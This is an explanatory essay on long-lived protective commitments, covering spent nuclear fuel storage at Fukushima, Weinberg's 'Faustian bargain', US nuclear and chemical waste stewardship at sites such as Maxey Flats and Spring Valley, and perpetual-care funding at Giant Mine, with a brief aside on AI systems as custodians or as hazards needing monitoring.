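# Protective commitments that need endless upkeep, and whether AI systems could keep them

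## What is a protective commitment that needs endless upkeep?

A protective commitment is a promise to keep people or things safe from a named harm for as long as that harm is possible. Its custodian is whoever has the job of keeping it, usually a public agency or a company, sometimes one person, and conceivably a machine. Some custodians are finished once they have built something and checked it, but others face endless upkeep because the protection lasts only while someone keeps inspecting, repairing, paying or policing. Examples include running a treatment plant for poisoned mine water and enforcing a ban on a weapon.

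Much of the thinking about endless upkeep comes from the nuclear industry, where engineers have three different ways of keeping spent fuel.

### Spent fuel in a pool, a cask and a repository

Fuel that comes out of a reactor is intensely radioactive, and the radioactivity makes heat. Workers therefore first put it in a deep pool of water, which cools the fuel and shields them from radiation. At Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant that an earthquake and tsunami struck on March 11, 2011, the reactor pools were almost 12 metres deep, with about 7 metres of water above the fuel racks. The pumps that moved the water through heat exchangers and topped up the pools ran on electricity.

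The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016), by a US expert committee, describes how the pumps and gauges failed at the four worst-hit units when the disaster cut off their electricity. Radiation and the danger of explosions kept staff off the decks around the fuel pools, and for almost two weeks nobody had a reading of water level or temperature. Crews tried dropping water from helicopters, which failed, then fire trucks and water cannons, which did little, and then concrete pump trucks, which worked. The committee judged this improvisation "clearly essential" to keeping the stored fuel intact.

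The committee estimated that without help, the water in the Unit 4 pool would have dropped to the middle of the fuel in 16 days. Once a pool is hot, nearly all the fuel's heat goes into evaporating water, which takes about 2.3 megajoules per kilogram. The Unit 4 pool held the whole core of a reactor that had shut down only 102 days earlier, and about 2.1 megawatts of the fuel's heat went into evaporation. At that rate, the pool would have lost 0.9 kilograms of water a second, or 79 tonnes a day. The Unit 1 pool held older fuel, with about 0.1 megawatts going into evaporation, and would have taken 229 days to reach the same level.

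Those figures apply only when nothing besides neglect goes wrong. A broken gate could drain a pool to just above the racks within hours. Inspectors later found one of the gates in the Unit 3 pool bent and out of place.

Fuel that has cooled for long enough can move to dry casks, heavy steel containers that shed their heat to the surrounding air. Nine of them, holding 408 fuel assemblies, stood in a low building near the Fukushima quay. The tsunami filled the building with seawater, sand and debris, cut its power and damaged its doors and ventilation louvres. Air kept flowing past the casks and cooled them without anyone's help. When inspectors looked inside in 2013, they found that no seawater had got in, no helium had got out and the fuel was undamaged. That is an impressive result, but it covers only two years. Steel corrodes and seals age, so fuel that stays above ground for long enough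 will need new casks and people to move it into them.

The third arrangement is a sealed repository deep in the rock, where the plan is to fill the tunnels, close them and leave. In *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote that one doesn't walk away from a reactor, or from its wastes unless they are "permanently sequestered", which is what a repository attempts to do. A repository can still go wrong, and the first American candidate, at Lyons, Kansas, did so before it opened. In *The Faustian Bargain* (1973), the economist Allen Kneese recalled that the salt beds there turned out to be full of old oil wells, and that earlier solution mining, which dissolves salt with water, had left an unknown amount of water behind.

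The work at the pool is active maintenance, meaning repeated work (inspection, repair, payment, enforcement) without which the protection stops. A passive safeguard keeps working unattended, at least for a stated period. The period matters because almost everything is passive for a while. A reactor core that loses its cooling gives workers minutes to hours to respond, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Spent Fuel Damage*. The American Nuclear Society cites an analysis that gives the operators of a typical pool more than six days, if the fuel has been there for 60 days and the water leaves only by boiling. Unit 1 had more than seven months. A cask plausibly has decades, and the designers of a repository hope its protection will outlast the danger.

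So active and passive are the ends of a scale. A safeguard's place on it depends on how long its protection survives neglect, and it needs a custodian if that protection would fail before the hazard ends. Soil caps and underground walls around buried waste can need custodians even though they look passive. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) warned that barriers around long-lived contaminants will need maintenance and in some cases complete replacement. US disposal rules let planners count on active custodians for 100 years at most.

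### The organisation, the commitment and the protection

People who think endless upkeep is feasible often point to the Dutch dikes. Weinberg did. In his 1978 paper he described a cadre of dedicated professionals who had kept the dikes up for about 1,000 years, and he wanted something similar for nuclear power. Kneese had already found the comparison poor, partly because the North Sea had broken through the dikes in the 1950s. (He believed that the flood had cost only property. In fact the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands.)

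They were both right about the dikes because they were talking about different things. The organisations that looked after the dikes had survived, and so had the Dutch commitment to keep the sea out, but the protection itself failed one night in February.

These three can also separate in other ways. An organisation can close while the protection continues, provided that someone else takes over the duty and the money to perform it. Weinberg, in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, worried about this handover. If an accident bankrupts the utility that owns a reactor, the damaged plant still needs care, perhaps more than before, and he doubted that anything guaranteed the resources for it. He wanted an arrangement that would keep someone responsible after the company failed.

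In the opposite failure, which is harder to spot, an agency can keep its name, offices and budget while its staff gradually stop taking the original danger seriously. Kneese thought success could cause this, because years without an accident make vigilance look unnecessary. He pointed to the three astronauts who died in a spacecraft fire at what was then one of the most careful engineering organisations in the world. Such an agency lacks what the political scientists Todd La Porte and Ann Keller call institutional constancy, the faithful keeping of a commitment over many generations of staff.

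The Egyptian pyramids, another favourite comparison of the period, still stand thousands of years after their custodians vanished. But royal tombs were meant to keep their contents safe, and Kneese noted that thieves had emptied most of them in ancient times. The long survival of a structure or institution is weak evidence that it protected what it was meant to protect.

### Weinberg's bargain

Weinberg could speak about this from experience, having led Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where he worked on the reactors whose consequences he was describing. In 1971 he gave a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* printed it in 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy". In its best-known passage, which the pro-nuclear blog Nuclear Green (2010) reproduces, he says that nuclear people have made a "Faustian bargain" with society.

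Ordinary reactors would give society energy more cheaply than fossil fuels and, with proper handling, almost without pollution. Breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn, would supply it almost without limit. In return, society would have to provide "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" to which it was quite unaccustomed. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, Weinberg wrote more concretely in *Nuclear energy* that society would need expertise, attention to detail and social stability.

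The reasoning behind the demand is roughly that a nuclear system does little harm while it works properly, so almost all the danger lies in its failing. Better engineering makes failure rarer but doesn't remove the radioactive material. Weinberg wrote in 1978 that a large reactor holds about 15 billion curies and will hold as much 500 years from now. A civilisation that means to run on fission permanently will therefore always need people who can handle radioactivity.

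Weinberg's remedy was to confine the whole industry to a few large sites and dedicate those sites to it permanently. This would reduce many problems. Closing down an old reactor, for instance, would just mean locking the door, because the people on the site would always know not to go in. The plan depends mostly on that "always", and Weinberg offered it only as a way to improve the odds. He said outright that nobody can guarantee institutions over such long periods, and reminded his audience that Hitler's thousand-year Reich had collapsed in about a decade.

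Kneese objected that a few decades of fission power would leave a burden of monitoring and management "essentially forever", and that the people who would carry most of it had no say. He did not think an economist's comparison of costs and benefits could settle whether that was acceptable, or that physicists and economists should settle it among themselves. He wanted Congress to decide openly.

Some two decades later, Weinberg (1996) reviewed whether each party had kept its side of the bargain, in *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, the Japanese translation of his own sequel to the *Science* article. He found mixed results on the energy. More than 400 ordinary reactors were running, and most of them covered their costs. The breeder also worked, with France's Phénix producing 1.13 new atoms of plutonium for every one it burned. But breeders were so expensive to build that he estimated uranium would have to sell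 for more than $500 a kilogram before they could compete, and it was selling for about $15. Limitless energy had therefore not arrived, at least not at a price anyone would pay, but there was still waste to look after. In general, the duty of care in such commitments does not shrink when the benefit disappoints.

Nuclear Green disputes the need for the bargain, arguing that molten-salt reactors, which Weinberg's own laboratory developed, could destroy the longest-lived parts of the waste, so society need not promise eternal vigilance. As an argument about commitments, this is sound, because destroying a hazard ends the need for protection, which no guard or vault can do. But even if the reactors worked as claimed, they would leave behind fission products, the lighter atoms formed when uranium splits, and some of the most troublesome of these need to be stored for centuries.

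### Hazards that fade, stay the same or grow

Radioactive waste needs isolating for a finite time because radioactivity decays. The fraction left after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the half-life. Caesium-137, a fission product, has a half-life of about 30 years, so roughly a thousandth of it remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239, with a half-life of about 24,100 years, has lost less than 1 percent by then. Kneese gave "two hundred thousand years" as the going estimate for isolating high-level waste. After that long, 0.3 percent of the plutonium remains.

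If a hazard fades, the custodian's job eventually ends, though sometimes only after an extremely long time. Weinberg thought most low-level waste could stay on site for a century or so and then be thrown out with ordinary garbage. Fading also makes later lapses less dangerous. The Unit 1 pool at Fukushima could have gone unattended about 14 times as long as the Unit 4 pool, largely because its fuel was older and cooler.

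Arsenic, by contrast, a chemical element common in the waste of some gold mines, does not decay. Keeping it out of the groundwater for 500 years brings the task no closer to an end. A permanent fleet of reactors would pose much the same problem, since fresh fuel would keep replacing the old.

Other hazards get worse over time. Knowledge of how to build a weapon does not decay, and the means of building it tend to spread. RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy* argues that expanding civilian nuclear power makes nuclear weapons "easier, quicker and cheaper" to get. As that happens, inspectors who do only as good a job as last year fall behind.

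A larger number of reactors can have the same effect. Weinberg used an estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. That means one every 200 years with 100 reactors, which he thought acceptable, but one every two years with 10,000. Each reactor is as safe as before, but would have to be 100 times safer to keep the rate at one meltdown every 200 years.

One role artificial intelligence could play is that of custodian. An AI custodian is an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, charged with keeping a protective commitment. The appeal is that software does not retire, and its operators can copy it to new machines when the old ones wear out. It is unclear, though, whether it would still be doing the same job after repeated copying.

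AI can also be a source of danger that people undertake to contain, for example by restricting who may build certain systems or by monitoring those already running. If dangerous systems become cheaper and easier to build, this hazard will grow, and keeping protections at their current level will not be enough. The same AI system can fill both roles. If people put one in charge of a waste site, someone has to keep checking it, which is a second commitment with its own custodian.

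## What does the record of nuclear waste stewardship show?

The United States had been building nuclear weapons for almost half a century when production largely stopped in 1989, and the work had contaminated soil, groundwater and buildings across the country. The Department of Energy inherited the contamination and set out to clean it up. By the late 1990s, the department had accepted that many sites would never be clean enough to abandon, so it planned to leave waste there and look after it for as long as it stayed dangerous. The department calls this long-term stewardship.

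The plan needed barriers to hold the waste in and institutional controls to keep people away from it. Institutional controls include guards, fences, markers, records, and rules such as a zoning law or a deed clause that forbids drilling a well. Under US law, a control is active if people must keep doing something, and passive if it relies on markers or records.

### The 2000 study

The department asked the National Research Council how to decide when a site could pass from cleanup to long-term care. A committee of 15, led by Thomas Leschine of the University of Washington, focused on the places named in the request, mainly the huge weapons sites at Hanford, Savannah River, Idaho and Oak Ridge, but also considered others (National Research Council, 2000).

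The department estimated that 109 of its 144 waste sites, including all four of the large ones, were unlikely ever to be fit for unrestricted use, in which anyone could farm, build or drill anywhere on the site. It had already spent about $50 billion on cleanup and expected to spend another $151 billion to $195 billion, but these sites would still need a custodian afterward. Some of the obstacles to a full cleanup were technical. Pumping out polluted groundwater and treating it could take decades or even centuries, and in a few places digging out the contamination would do more damage than leaving it. Many of the other obstacles were financial or political.

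The committee compared managing such a site to a three-legged stool, whose legs are reducing the contamination, isolating what remains, and stewardship, which covers institutional controls along with monitoring, repair, record-keeping and research. Every site needs some mixture of the three, but the committee preferred removing contamination to isolating it, and preferred either to any stewardship measure with a high risk of failure. Contamination that workers have removed can't hurt anyone at that site, even if stewardship later fails.

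In its best-known instruction, the committee told planners to assume that many barriers and stewardship measures "will eventually fail". It also told them to assume that much of what scientists believed about buried waste might be wrong. In Idaho, for example, scientists had long thought that contaminants from one waste complex would take tens of thousands of years to travel through the ground beneath it, but had recently cut the estimate to a few tens of years.

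The committee's instruction is a rule for prudent planning, based on known cases and expert judgement rather than a measured failure rate. One of the National Research Council's findings is headed "Institutional Controls Will Fail", but under that heading the committee claims only that failures are likely, possibly in the near term. It did not calculate a failure rate because it thought the sites too varied, and the future of science and institutions too uncertain.

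The committee did want someone to attempt the measurement. Analysts of a deep repository for high-level waste had to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. No one applied a comparable standard to county zoning boards. The committee pointed out that if analysts judge guards and deeds by an easier test than rock and steel, the guards and deeds can look safer simply because the analysts have considered fewer ways they could fail.

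It also gave the department five principles for planning:

- **Plan for uncertainty.** Planners should start from a wide range of possible outcomes, instead of choosing the likeliest one and adding error bars, and should avoid closing off later options.
- **Plan for fallibility.** Besides removing contamination where they can, planners should keep hazards visible, for instance by turning a site into a nuclear history park, and should favour land uses that change slowly, such as nature reserves.
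- **Build the right incentives.** The custodian needs stable funding, and there could be rewards for citizens who detect lapses.
- **Pay for research.** This includes research on how organisations behave as well as on how waste moves.
- **Follow through.** Someone must revisit each decision on a schedule and act on what they learn.

The last principle is hard to follow because a custodian must keep its purpose for generations while changing its methods whenever the old ones stop working. The committee admitted that measures that make an institution more stable can make it less flexible, and it found little evidence that existing institutions would act on new information as reliably as the waste required. It thought one might argue for stewardship as an alternative to cleanup for periods of tens to a few hundred years, but that stewardship might not be acceptable at all for problems lasting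 many thousands of years.

### The 2003 status report

The department then requested a second study, whose committee included Todd La Porte, a political scientist who helped develop the idea of institutional constancy. The study produced the National Research Council's *Long-Term Stewardship of DOE Legacy Waste Sites* (2003), which is only a status report because the department asked the committee to stop gathering information early. By then the members had visited three sites: Mound and Fernald in Ohio, and Moab in Utah.

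The committee found that the department planned cleanup first and stewardship second. One group decided how much waste to leave, and the stewards had to manage what remained. In its summary, published by the National Academies, the committee credits the department with some progress on paper but calls stewardship "an afterthought in practice". This mattered more because the department was trying to speed up its cleanups, and a faster cleanup that leaves more waste behind makes any later lapse in stewardship more dangerous.

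The committee listed seven jobs for a steward of long-lived hazards. The steward must act as a guardian who stops dangerous activities on the site and a watchman who monitors it and raises the alarm. The steward must also manage the land, repair whatever breaks, keep the records, teach the neighbours what is underground and make sure there is money for all of this. Few of these jobs resemble the engineering the department was good at.

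The committee also criticized regulators for approving remedies with little provision for stewardship, on the assumption that institutional controls were "self-executing and self-enforcing". Three sites and an interrupted study are weak evidence for a conclusion about more than 100 sites, and the committee acknowledged that its findings were limited. Still, the law at the time gave regulators little reason to ask for more stewardship.

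### What US law required

Two law professors, John Applegate (who later sat on the 2003 committee) and Stephen Dycus, had already reviewed that law in *Institutional Controls or Emperor's Clothes* (1998). They began with how regulators calculate risk. The risk from a poison depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people, so the calculated risk falls if nobody touches the soil, even though the poison is still there. A regulator can therefore approve a cheaper cleanup by assuming that people will use the land only in certain ways.

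The savings can be large. In one study of US Air Force facilities, assuming commercial use instead of housing raised the acceptable level of leftover contamination tenfold. But the cleanup is adequate only while that assumption holds. If a developer later builds houses on the land, families could live above ten times the contamination regulators would have accepted for housing. Applegate and Dycus concluded that this approach is legitimate only where the controls on future use work, and they doubted that the existing controls would work for long.

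The rules they examined looked ahead over very different periods:

| What the rule covered | How far ahead it looked |
|---|---|
| Care of a hazardous waste disposal site after closure | 30 years |
| Keeping records under the Superfund cleanup law | 50 years |
| Reliance on active controls at deep repositories and uranium mill tailings | 100 years at most |
| Low-level radioactive waste | 500 years |
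| Decommissioned nuclear facilities and uranium mill tailings | 1,000 years where reasonably achievable, 200 at minimum |
| Isolation of waste at the deep repository in New Mexico | 10,000 years |

As a rule of thumb, a radioactive material stays hazardous for about ten half-lives, which is nearly 300 years for strontium-90 and about 240,000 years for plutonium-239. The duty to keep the records could therefore end long before the need for them does. Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up hazardous sites, does require a review every five years for as long as hazardous material remains, but it did not create any institution capable of carrying out such reviews for centuries.

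The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites, sensibly allows for the failure of controls in one of its rules, as its staff explained at the *Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste 124th Meeting* (2001). An owner who wants to close a contaminated site with restrictions on its use must show that nobody will receive more than 25 millirem of radiation a year while the controls work, or more than 100 millirem, the ordinary public limit, if they fail. In rare cases the second limit can be 500, but the site then needs more durable controls and a check every five years, so that someone should notice a failure within that time.

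Custodians were hard to find under the rule. In January 2001, about 10 to 12 sites were pursuing restricted closure, most of them contaminated with uranium or thorium and needing controls for up to 1,000 years. None had completed the process. The staff reported difficulty finding a government or other third party willing to take on the responsibility permanently, and said some state and local governments were plainly unwilling.

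### Maxey Flats, Kentucky

Kentucky already had experience with such a responsibility. It opened the Maxey Flats site in 1963 because it hoped to make money, according to a state scientist interviewed for *Maxey Flats* (Wallace, 2024). A private company ran the site under a state licence and buried low-level radioactive waste from hospitals, universities, companies and the military in 52 shallow trenches. The trenches had no liner under the waste and no system to collect water that ran through it. Protection therefore depended on the soil, the company and the state's monitoring.

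The monitoring worked. In 1972 the state's checks found signs that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that travels with water, was escaping. Rain had been entering the trenches, mixing with the waste and overflowing. A state study confirmed the leak in 1974, and in 1977 the state ordered the company to stop burying waste. By then the site held about 4.75 million cubic feet of it. Two years later the company lost its licence and Kentucky took over care of the site.

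It is less certain how far the other contaminants travelled. Los Alamos National Laboratory reviewed research at the site going back to 1963 and concluded that, with the possible exception of tritium, nobody had conclusively shown whether waste was leaving the site underground. Some plutonium had moved a short distance.

The upkeep then created hazards of its own. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's *Fourth Five-Year Review Report for Maxey Flats Disposal Site* (2017) describes an evaporator that workers ran from 1973 to 1986 to boil down more than 6 million gallons of contaminated liquid. Workers also stored liquid in eleven 20,000-gallon tanks. By 1988 the tanks had been there for 10 to 15 years and had become an emergency, because water had got into their building and covered the valves, which could freeze and burst. When the companies and institutions responsible for the waste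 declined to help, the agency installed heaters itself. It then solidified about 286,000 gallons of radioactive liquid into 216 blocks, which workers buried on the site.

The first cap of the main cleanup, a plastic liner laid in 2003, turned brittle. The state scientist told Wallace that in cold weather it would almost shatter like glass. Workers had to keep welding new panels over the breaks until the state replaced the liner with a tougher material. Construction of the final cap began in 2015. *Kentucky Governor Kicks Off Final Phase of Maxey Flats Cleanup* (Dillon, 2015) put the price of the cap alone at $35.2 million, which excludes the previous four decades of pumping, evaporating, burying and patching. The final cap also needed attention at once, because rainwater running off it by a new route eroded a channel on the western hillside.

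Maxey Flats failed as a burial ground, but its stewardship is now rather encouraging. EPA reported about 95 inspections of the temporary cap each year from 2012 to 2016, with no persistent problems. In 2016, tritium in the stream at the official checkpoint averaged 0.39 picocuries per millilitre, far below the action level of 20.

But this good result has to last much longer. Kentucky must maintain and control the site for 100 years after completion, and then monitor and maintain it "in perpetuity". Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so less than half a percent of today's tritium will be left after the 100 years. The trenches also contain plutonium-239, and more than 99 percent of that will remain.

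### Spring Valley, Washington, D.C.

The waste at Spring Valley was chemical, not nuclear, but the case shows what can happen when people bury a hazard and give nobody the job of remembering it. In 1917 and 1918 the US Army tested poison gases on the campus of American University and on nearby farmland, then a rural part of Washington. After the war, soldiers and scientists buried leftover shells and chemicals in unmarked pits. They called the place Death Valley, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Developers later built one of the city's most expensive neighbourhoods there.

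On January 5, 1993, a worker digging a utility trench hit some of the munitions. *Public involvement case study*, a paper from the Army Corps of Engineers, describes how emergency crews and soldiers in chemical suits arrived, officials evacuated residents, and homeowners began to panic. The Army removed 141 pieces of ordnance from the pit, including 43 suspected chemical weapons. According to the federal disaster agency FEMA, a search of historical records then showed that wartime testing had covered about 661 acres, in an area that now has about 1,600 private homes.

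Washingtonian (2000) found that a campus publication had mentioned buried weapons in 1921, and that by 1986 both the university and the Army knew of "possible burial sites". Homeowners learned of them only after the trench worker did. A developer sued, and in 1997 a federal judge ruled that the Army had had a duty to warn people. The 1921 record, a type of safeguard often called a passive control, protected nobody for 72 years because no one had the job of reading it and telling the people who lived there.

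The next custodians also made a mistake. In June 1995 the Army adopted a decision of "No Further Action", though it accepted responsibility for anything found later. The Corps then announced that there was nothing more to find. In 1996 the city's health department told the EPA that it had uncovered FEMA records with new information about the site. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The House Over Hades* follows the Loughlins, a family who moved into the neighbourhood after the Corps' announcement and whose home turned out to have its own toxic history.

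By the end of fiscal year 2001, the Defense Department had spent over $50 million on the site. GAO's *Environmental Contamination* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, concluded that the number of hazards still in the ground was unknown. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2010 the cleanup had removed 84 chemical shells, more than 1,000 conventional munitions and at least 44,000 tons of contaminated soil and debris.

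### Broken restrictions and missed inspections

Even when authorities write a restriction down, people can break it quickly. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the federal government sold some land in the early 1990s for a golf course. The deed prohibited any use of the groundwater, which contained trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. Within a few years, the Department of Energy discovered that someone was drilling a well to water the course. The National Research Council reports that the department caught the problem in time and then tightened its oversight of deeds in the area. Also at Oak Ridge, signs warning of contamination in a creek soon deteriorated and disappeared.

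In another Oak Ridge building, workers had decontaminated the walls only up to eight feet from the floor, and a rule forbade any activity above that height. The committee expected that users would one day forget the rule. It said this was a guess, but it seems plausible, since a tenant changing a light bulb in 2080 is unlikely to think of the rule.

The most famous broken restriction is at a non-federal site, Love Canal in the city of Niagara Falls. In 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. More than 20,000 tons of chemical waste lay under a layer of dirt, and by most accounts the deed warned of it. Two years later an elementary school stood on top of the waste. By the late 1950s residents were complaining of smells, black sludge and chemical burns on their children, but officials did not take them seriously for nearly two decades.

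Zoning is often weaker than a deed, because local governments can change it. Pendergrass (1999), in *Sustainable Redevelopment of Brownfields*, explains that zoning boards try to avoid conflict, so they are much less likely to approve a change if neighbours object. One reason zoning lapses is that neighbours don't object when they don't know about buried poison.

In 1972, islanders began to return to Bikini Atoll, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958. They were told to avoid local food and limit how many coconuts they ate. Officials had underestimated how important coconuts were in the islanders' diet. They had also relied on studies of continental soils, but trees took up far more radioactive caesium from Bikini's coral soil. By 1978, many islanders had received doses far above even the highest forecasts. The dietary rule had failed, but officials had arranged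 medical monitoring in case doses exceeded the limits, and it revealed the problem and helped trace it to the coconuts. The mistake put the islanders' health at risk and took away their hope of living there in the traditional way.

Government audits give a broader view than individual cases. In 1976, GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Land Disposal of Radioactive Wastes* called the subject "a problem of centuries" and noted that burial sites had been in use for between 4 and more than 30 years. A later EPA audit found that 143 of the five-year reviews required by Superfund were overdue as of March 31, 1999, by an average of 17 months. The backlog had tripled since an audit in 1995. These reviews are meant to catch failures in a site's other protections, but they were falling behind less than 20 years after Congress passed the law that requires them.

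A late review means that nobody was formally checking for some extra months, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was exposed to anything. The Energy Department's own 1997 draft study similarly found "little or no evidence" that the enforcement and maintenance of institutional controls were effective. That could be because the controls fail, or because few people had looked.

### The sites today, and the missing successes

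The department created an Office of Legacy Management in 2003 to take over sites after cleanup, and the office now has roughly 100 of them, including Fernald and Mound. This partly answers the complaint that stewardship was nobody's main job. But the office is not the steward everywhere. At Maxey Flats, it only manages records, and Kentucky is the steward (U.S. Department of Energy, 2022). A small state team was still monitoring that site daily in 2024.

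Spring Valley now follows the same routine. The Army Corps of Engineers has finished work at Glenbrook Road, the most complex of the burial areas according to the military news item *Army Corps marks completion of remediation, restoration efforts* (DVIDS). In 2024 the Corps released its first five-year review of the neighbourhood. Dyer (2024), a local blogger, complained that the review was nearly 300 pages of technical material and that the public learned of it from a small notice at the back of a newspaper's sports section. If he is right, the Corps has kept records much better than it has informed the public.

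These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that stewardship nearly always fails. Lawyers, reporters and expert committees write about the school on the chemical dump, but not about a fence that has stood for 30 years around a field where nothing happened. Applegate and Dycus estimated that some waste might remain indefinitely at nearly half a million private industrial sites in the United States. We can't tell from a handful of notorious failures how often controls fail across so many sites. Pendergrass notes that governments have long used similar controls for floods, earthquakes and buried gas pipelines, with both successes and failures, and the 2000 committee also acknowledged some evidence of success.

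The known cases could also make stewardship look better than it is, because some sites with no reported problems have problems that nobody has found yet. Spring Valley would have counted as a site with no reported problems from 1918 to 1993. Neighbours wouldn't see contamination in groundwater, and a broken rule can go unnoticed for years if an inspection is late.

A fair estimate of how well these arrangements work would require visiting a random sample of restricted sites, checking whether the fences, deeds and wells match the paperwork, and continuing to check them over a long period. Most of the arrangements are only a few decades old, so even an excellent record so far would cover a small part of the time the waste needs looking after.

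## What became of funds and institutions set up to give care forever?

Kentucky must maintain Maxey Flats in perpetuity, so someone must keep paying for it. A government can fund the work from each year's budget, or someone can set up a perpetual-care fund, which invests a large sum at the start and spends only the earnings. People have used versions of this arrangement for more than a thousand years to pay for graves, prayers, fountains and, recently, the treatment of poisoned water.

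### The price of forever

Suppose upkeep costs *C* a year and the fund earns a real return *r*, meaning the return left after inflation. If the managers spend only that return, the capital keeps its value and can pay the same bill every year. The capital *K* must therefore satisfy *rK* = *C*, which gives

*K* = *C* / *r*

Upkeep can also get more expensive faster than prices in general. If its cost outgrows inflation by a rate *g*, the managers have to leave part of the return in the fund so that the capital grows along with the bill. They can spend only *r* − *g* of it, so

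*K* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

The second formula works only when *r* is larger than *g*. If costs grow as fast as the investments do, no finite sum is enough.

Giant Mine, an old gold mine in Canada's Northwest Territories, is a good case to try this on. In 2010, the governments responsible for it estimated that long-term upkeep would cost 1.9 million Canadian dollars a year. By 2019 the estimate had risen to about $6 million, according to Deloitte's *Development of Options for Consideration for Long Term Funding for Giant Mine* (2019), a study by the consulting firm for the Canadian government. The formulas give these amounts of capital, in Canadian dollars:

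| Assumption | Upkeep of $1.9 million a year | Upkeep of $6 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% real return, steady costs | $63 million | $200 million |
| 3% real return, costs outgrow inflation by 1% a year | $95 million | $300 million |
| 1% real return, steady costs | $190 million | $600 million |

A $63 million fund that looked ample in 2010 would have been less than a third of what the 2019 estimate required. Some of the increase in estimated cost came from including more items, such as an independent oversight board at $900,000 a year, but even without the board the 2019 estimate averages almost $4.8 million a year.

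Deloitte calculated that a fund meant to last 100 years would need $231 million at a 3 percent real return, $175 million at 4 percent and $507 million at 1 percent. The $231 million is more than the $200 million in the table, even though it covers only a century, because it includes annual management fees of 1 percent of the fund, which take a third of a 3 percent return.

Funding care for a century costs nearly as much as funding it forever. At a 3 percent return, paying $1.9 million a year takes about $60 million for 100 years and $63.3 million forever. The extra $3.3 million, left alone for a century, would grow to the full $63 million.

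That result depends on a steady return, which no real investment provides. If a $63 million fund loses 30 percent of its value in its first year, it has $44 million left and then needs a real return of 4.3 percent to pay the same bill. University endowments spend less in bad years, and Deloitte found that some paid nothing in certain years. A university can postpone a new professorship, but a year without money at Giant Mine would leave its water untreated for that year, which Deloitte called a critical failure.

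### Giant Mine

The mine is on the edge of Yellowknife, a city of about 20,000 people. Kevin O'Reilly, a resident who campaigned for years for better oversight of the site, tells its history in a chapter of Keeling and Sandlos's *Mining and Communities in Northern Canada*. The gold was locked in a mineral containing arsenic, so the operators roasted the ore. Roasting released arsenic trioxide, a dust that causes cancer and dissolves easily in water. In 1951 at least one child from the Yellowknives Dene First Nation died after drinking melted snow, and the company paid the family $750.

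That October the company installed equipment to catch the dust, which it then blew into empty parts of the mine and, later, into chambers dug for the purpose. There are now 237,000 tonnes of it underground. Until the 1980s, the theory was that permafrost would hold it there permanently, though an engineer at the mine had warned that nobody would have much control over the material once it was underground. The chambers now leak arsenic into the mine water, which workers have to pump out and treat.

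The last long-term owner, Royal Oak Mines, went into receivership in April 1999. Regulators held $400,000 of its money as security for the cleanup. At a 3 percent return, that would yield $12,000 a year for upkeep, but pumping the water alone cost about $2 million. The federal government sold the mine for $10 to another company, which ran it for a while in exchange for a promise that it would not be liable for the earlier pollution. By O'Reilly's figures, the mine's owners had made $867 million in profit over its life and paid $16 million in royalties.

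The government plans to freeze the dust where it lies. Workers install thermosyphons around the chambers. These sealed tubes contain pressurised gas that carries heat out of the ground whenever the air above is colder, without electricity. They need little attention from year to year, but they slowly lose their gas, and if nobody replaces them the ground can thaw. The original plan also called for rebuilding the water treatment plant about every 25 years and replacing pumps and electrical equipment every 10 to 25 years. Because arsenic does not decay, this work had no end date.

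The City of Yellowknife forced an environmental assessment of the plan. The Mackenzie Valley Environmental Impact Review Board's *Report of Environmental Assessment and Reasons for Decision* (2013) contains the evidence and the verdict. Residents doubted that officials in Ottawa would stay interested for centuries. Fred Sangris, a former chief of the Yellowknives Dene, told the hearing that "forever" reaches beyond the moon and stars for his people, but "means ten years" for the federal government.

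The government intended to pay for the upkeep with money that Parliament votes each year. It told the board that this funding had been reliable so far and that it could not bind future governments. In *Giant Mine Perpetual Care Funding Options*, a study for the First Nation and the local group Alternatives North, Taylor and Kenyon (2012) pointed out that there is less pressure to keep spending on the site once the main cleanup is finished, because it becomes a much smaller liability in the public accounts. They favoured a trust fund.

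Conflicting cost estimates weakened the government's case. In September 2012, its officials told the hearing the cleanup would cost about $450 million, but an internal document from the same month put the total at $904 million. Alternatives North obtained the document under the access-to-information law.

The Review Board refused to approve freezing without an end date. It allowed freezing only as an interim solution, for at most 100 years, with an independent review every 20 years and funded research into a permanent fix. The board reasoned that the climate projections behind the design covered only 100 years, and that the design's safety margins were good enough for a century but not forever. A century would also give engineers time to find something better, and the language and culture of the people living nearby would probably still be recognizable at the end of it.

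The board also said it accepted that the government would have the means and the will to manage the site for 100 years. This is hard to reconcile with another chapter of the same decision, where the board calls funding priorities over that period uncertain and expects shortfalls to be as likely at Giant as elsewhere. Yet the board only suggested the trust fund. Its binding measure required the government to study its options and publish a report.

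In August 2014, Aboriginal Affairs and Northern Development Canada (2014) announced that the government had accepted the assessment, with changes to eight of the measures. Deloitte then wrote the study that fulfilled the measure on funding, but did not recommend any option. It noted that a trust would add up to 22 percent to costs, and that federal rules don't normally let a department hand its own responsibilities to a fund. The Giant Mine Remediation Project (2025) marks the funding measure as "Complete" in its annual report, but the government has completed only the study. Deloitte expected talks about the actual money to begin roughly ten years later.

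The same table gives the 100-year limit an even odder status, "No Action Required". In a sense that is correct, since nobody can comply with the limit until the twenty-second century. But if no permanent solution is found, someone will have to keep freezing the ground or let the arsenic dust thaw, whatever the board decided in 2013. The limit's practical value lies in the reviews and research that came with it.

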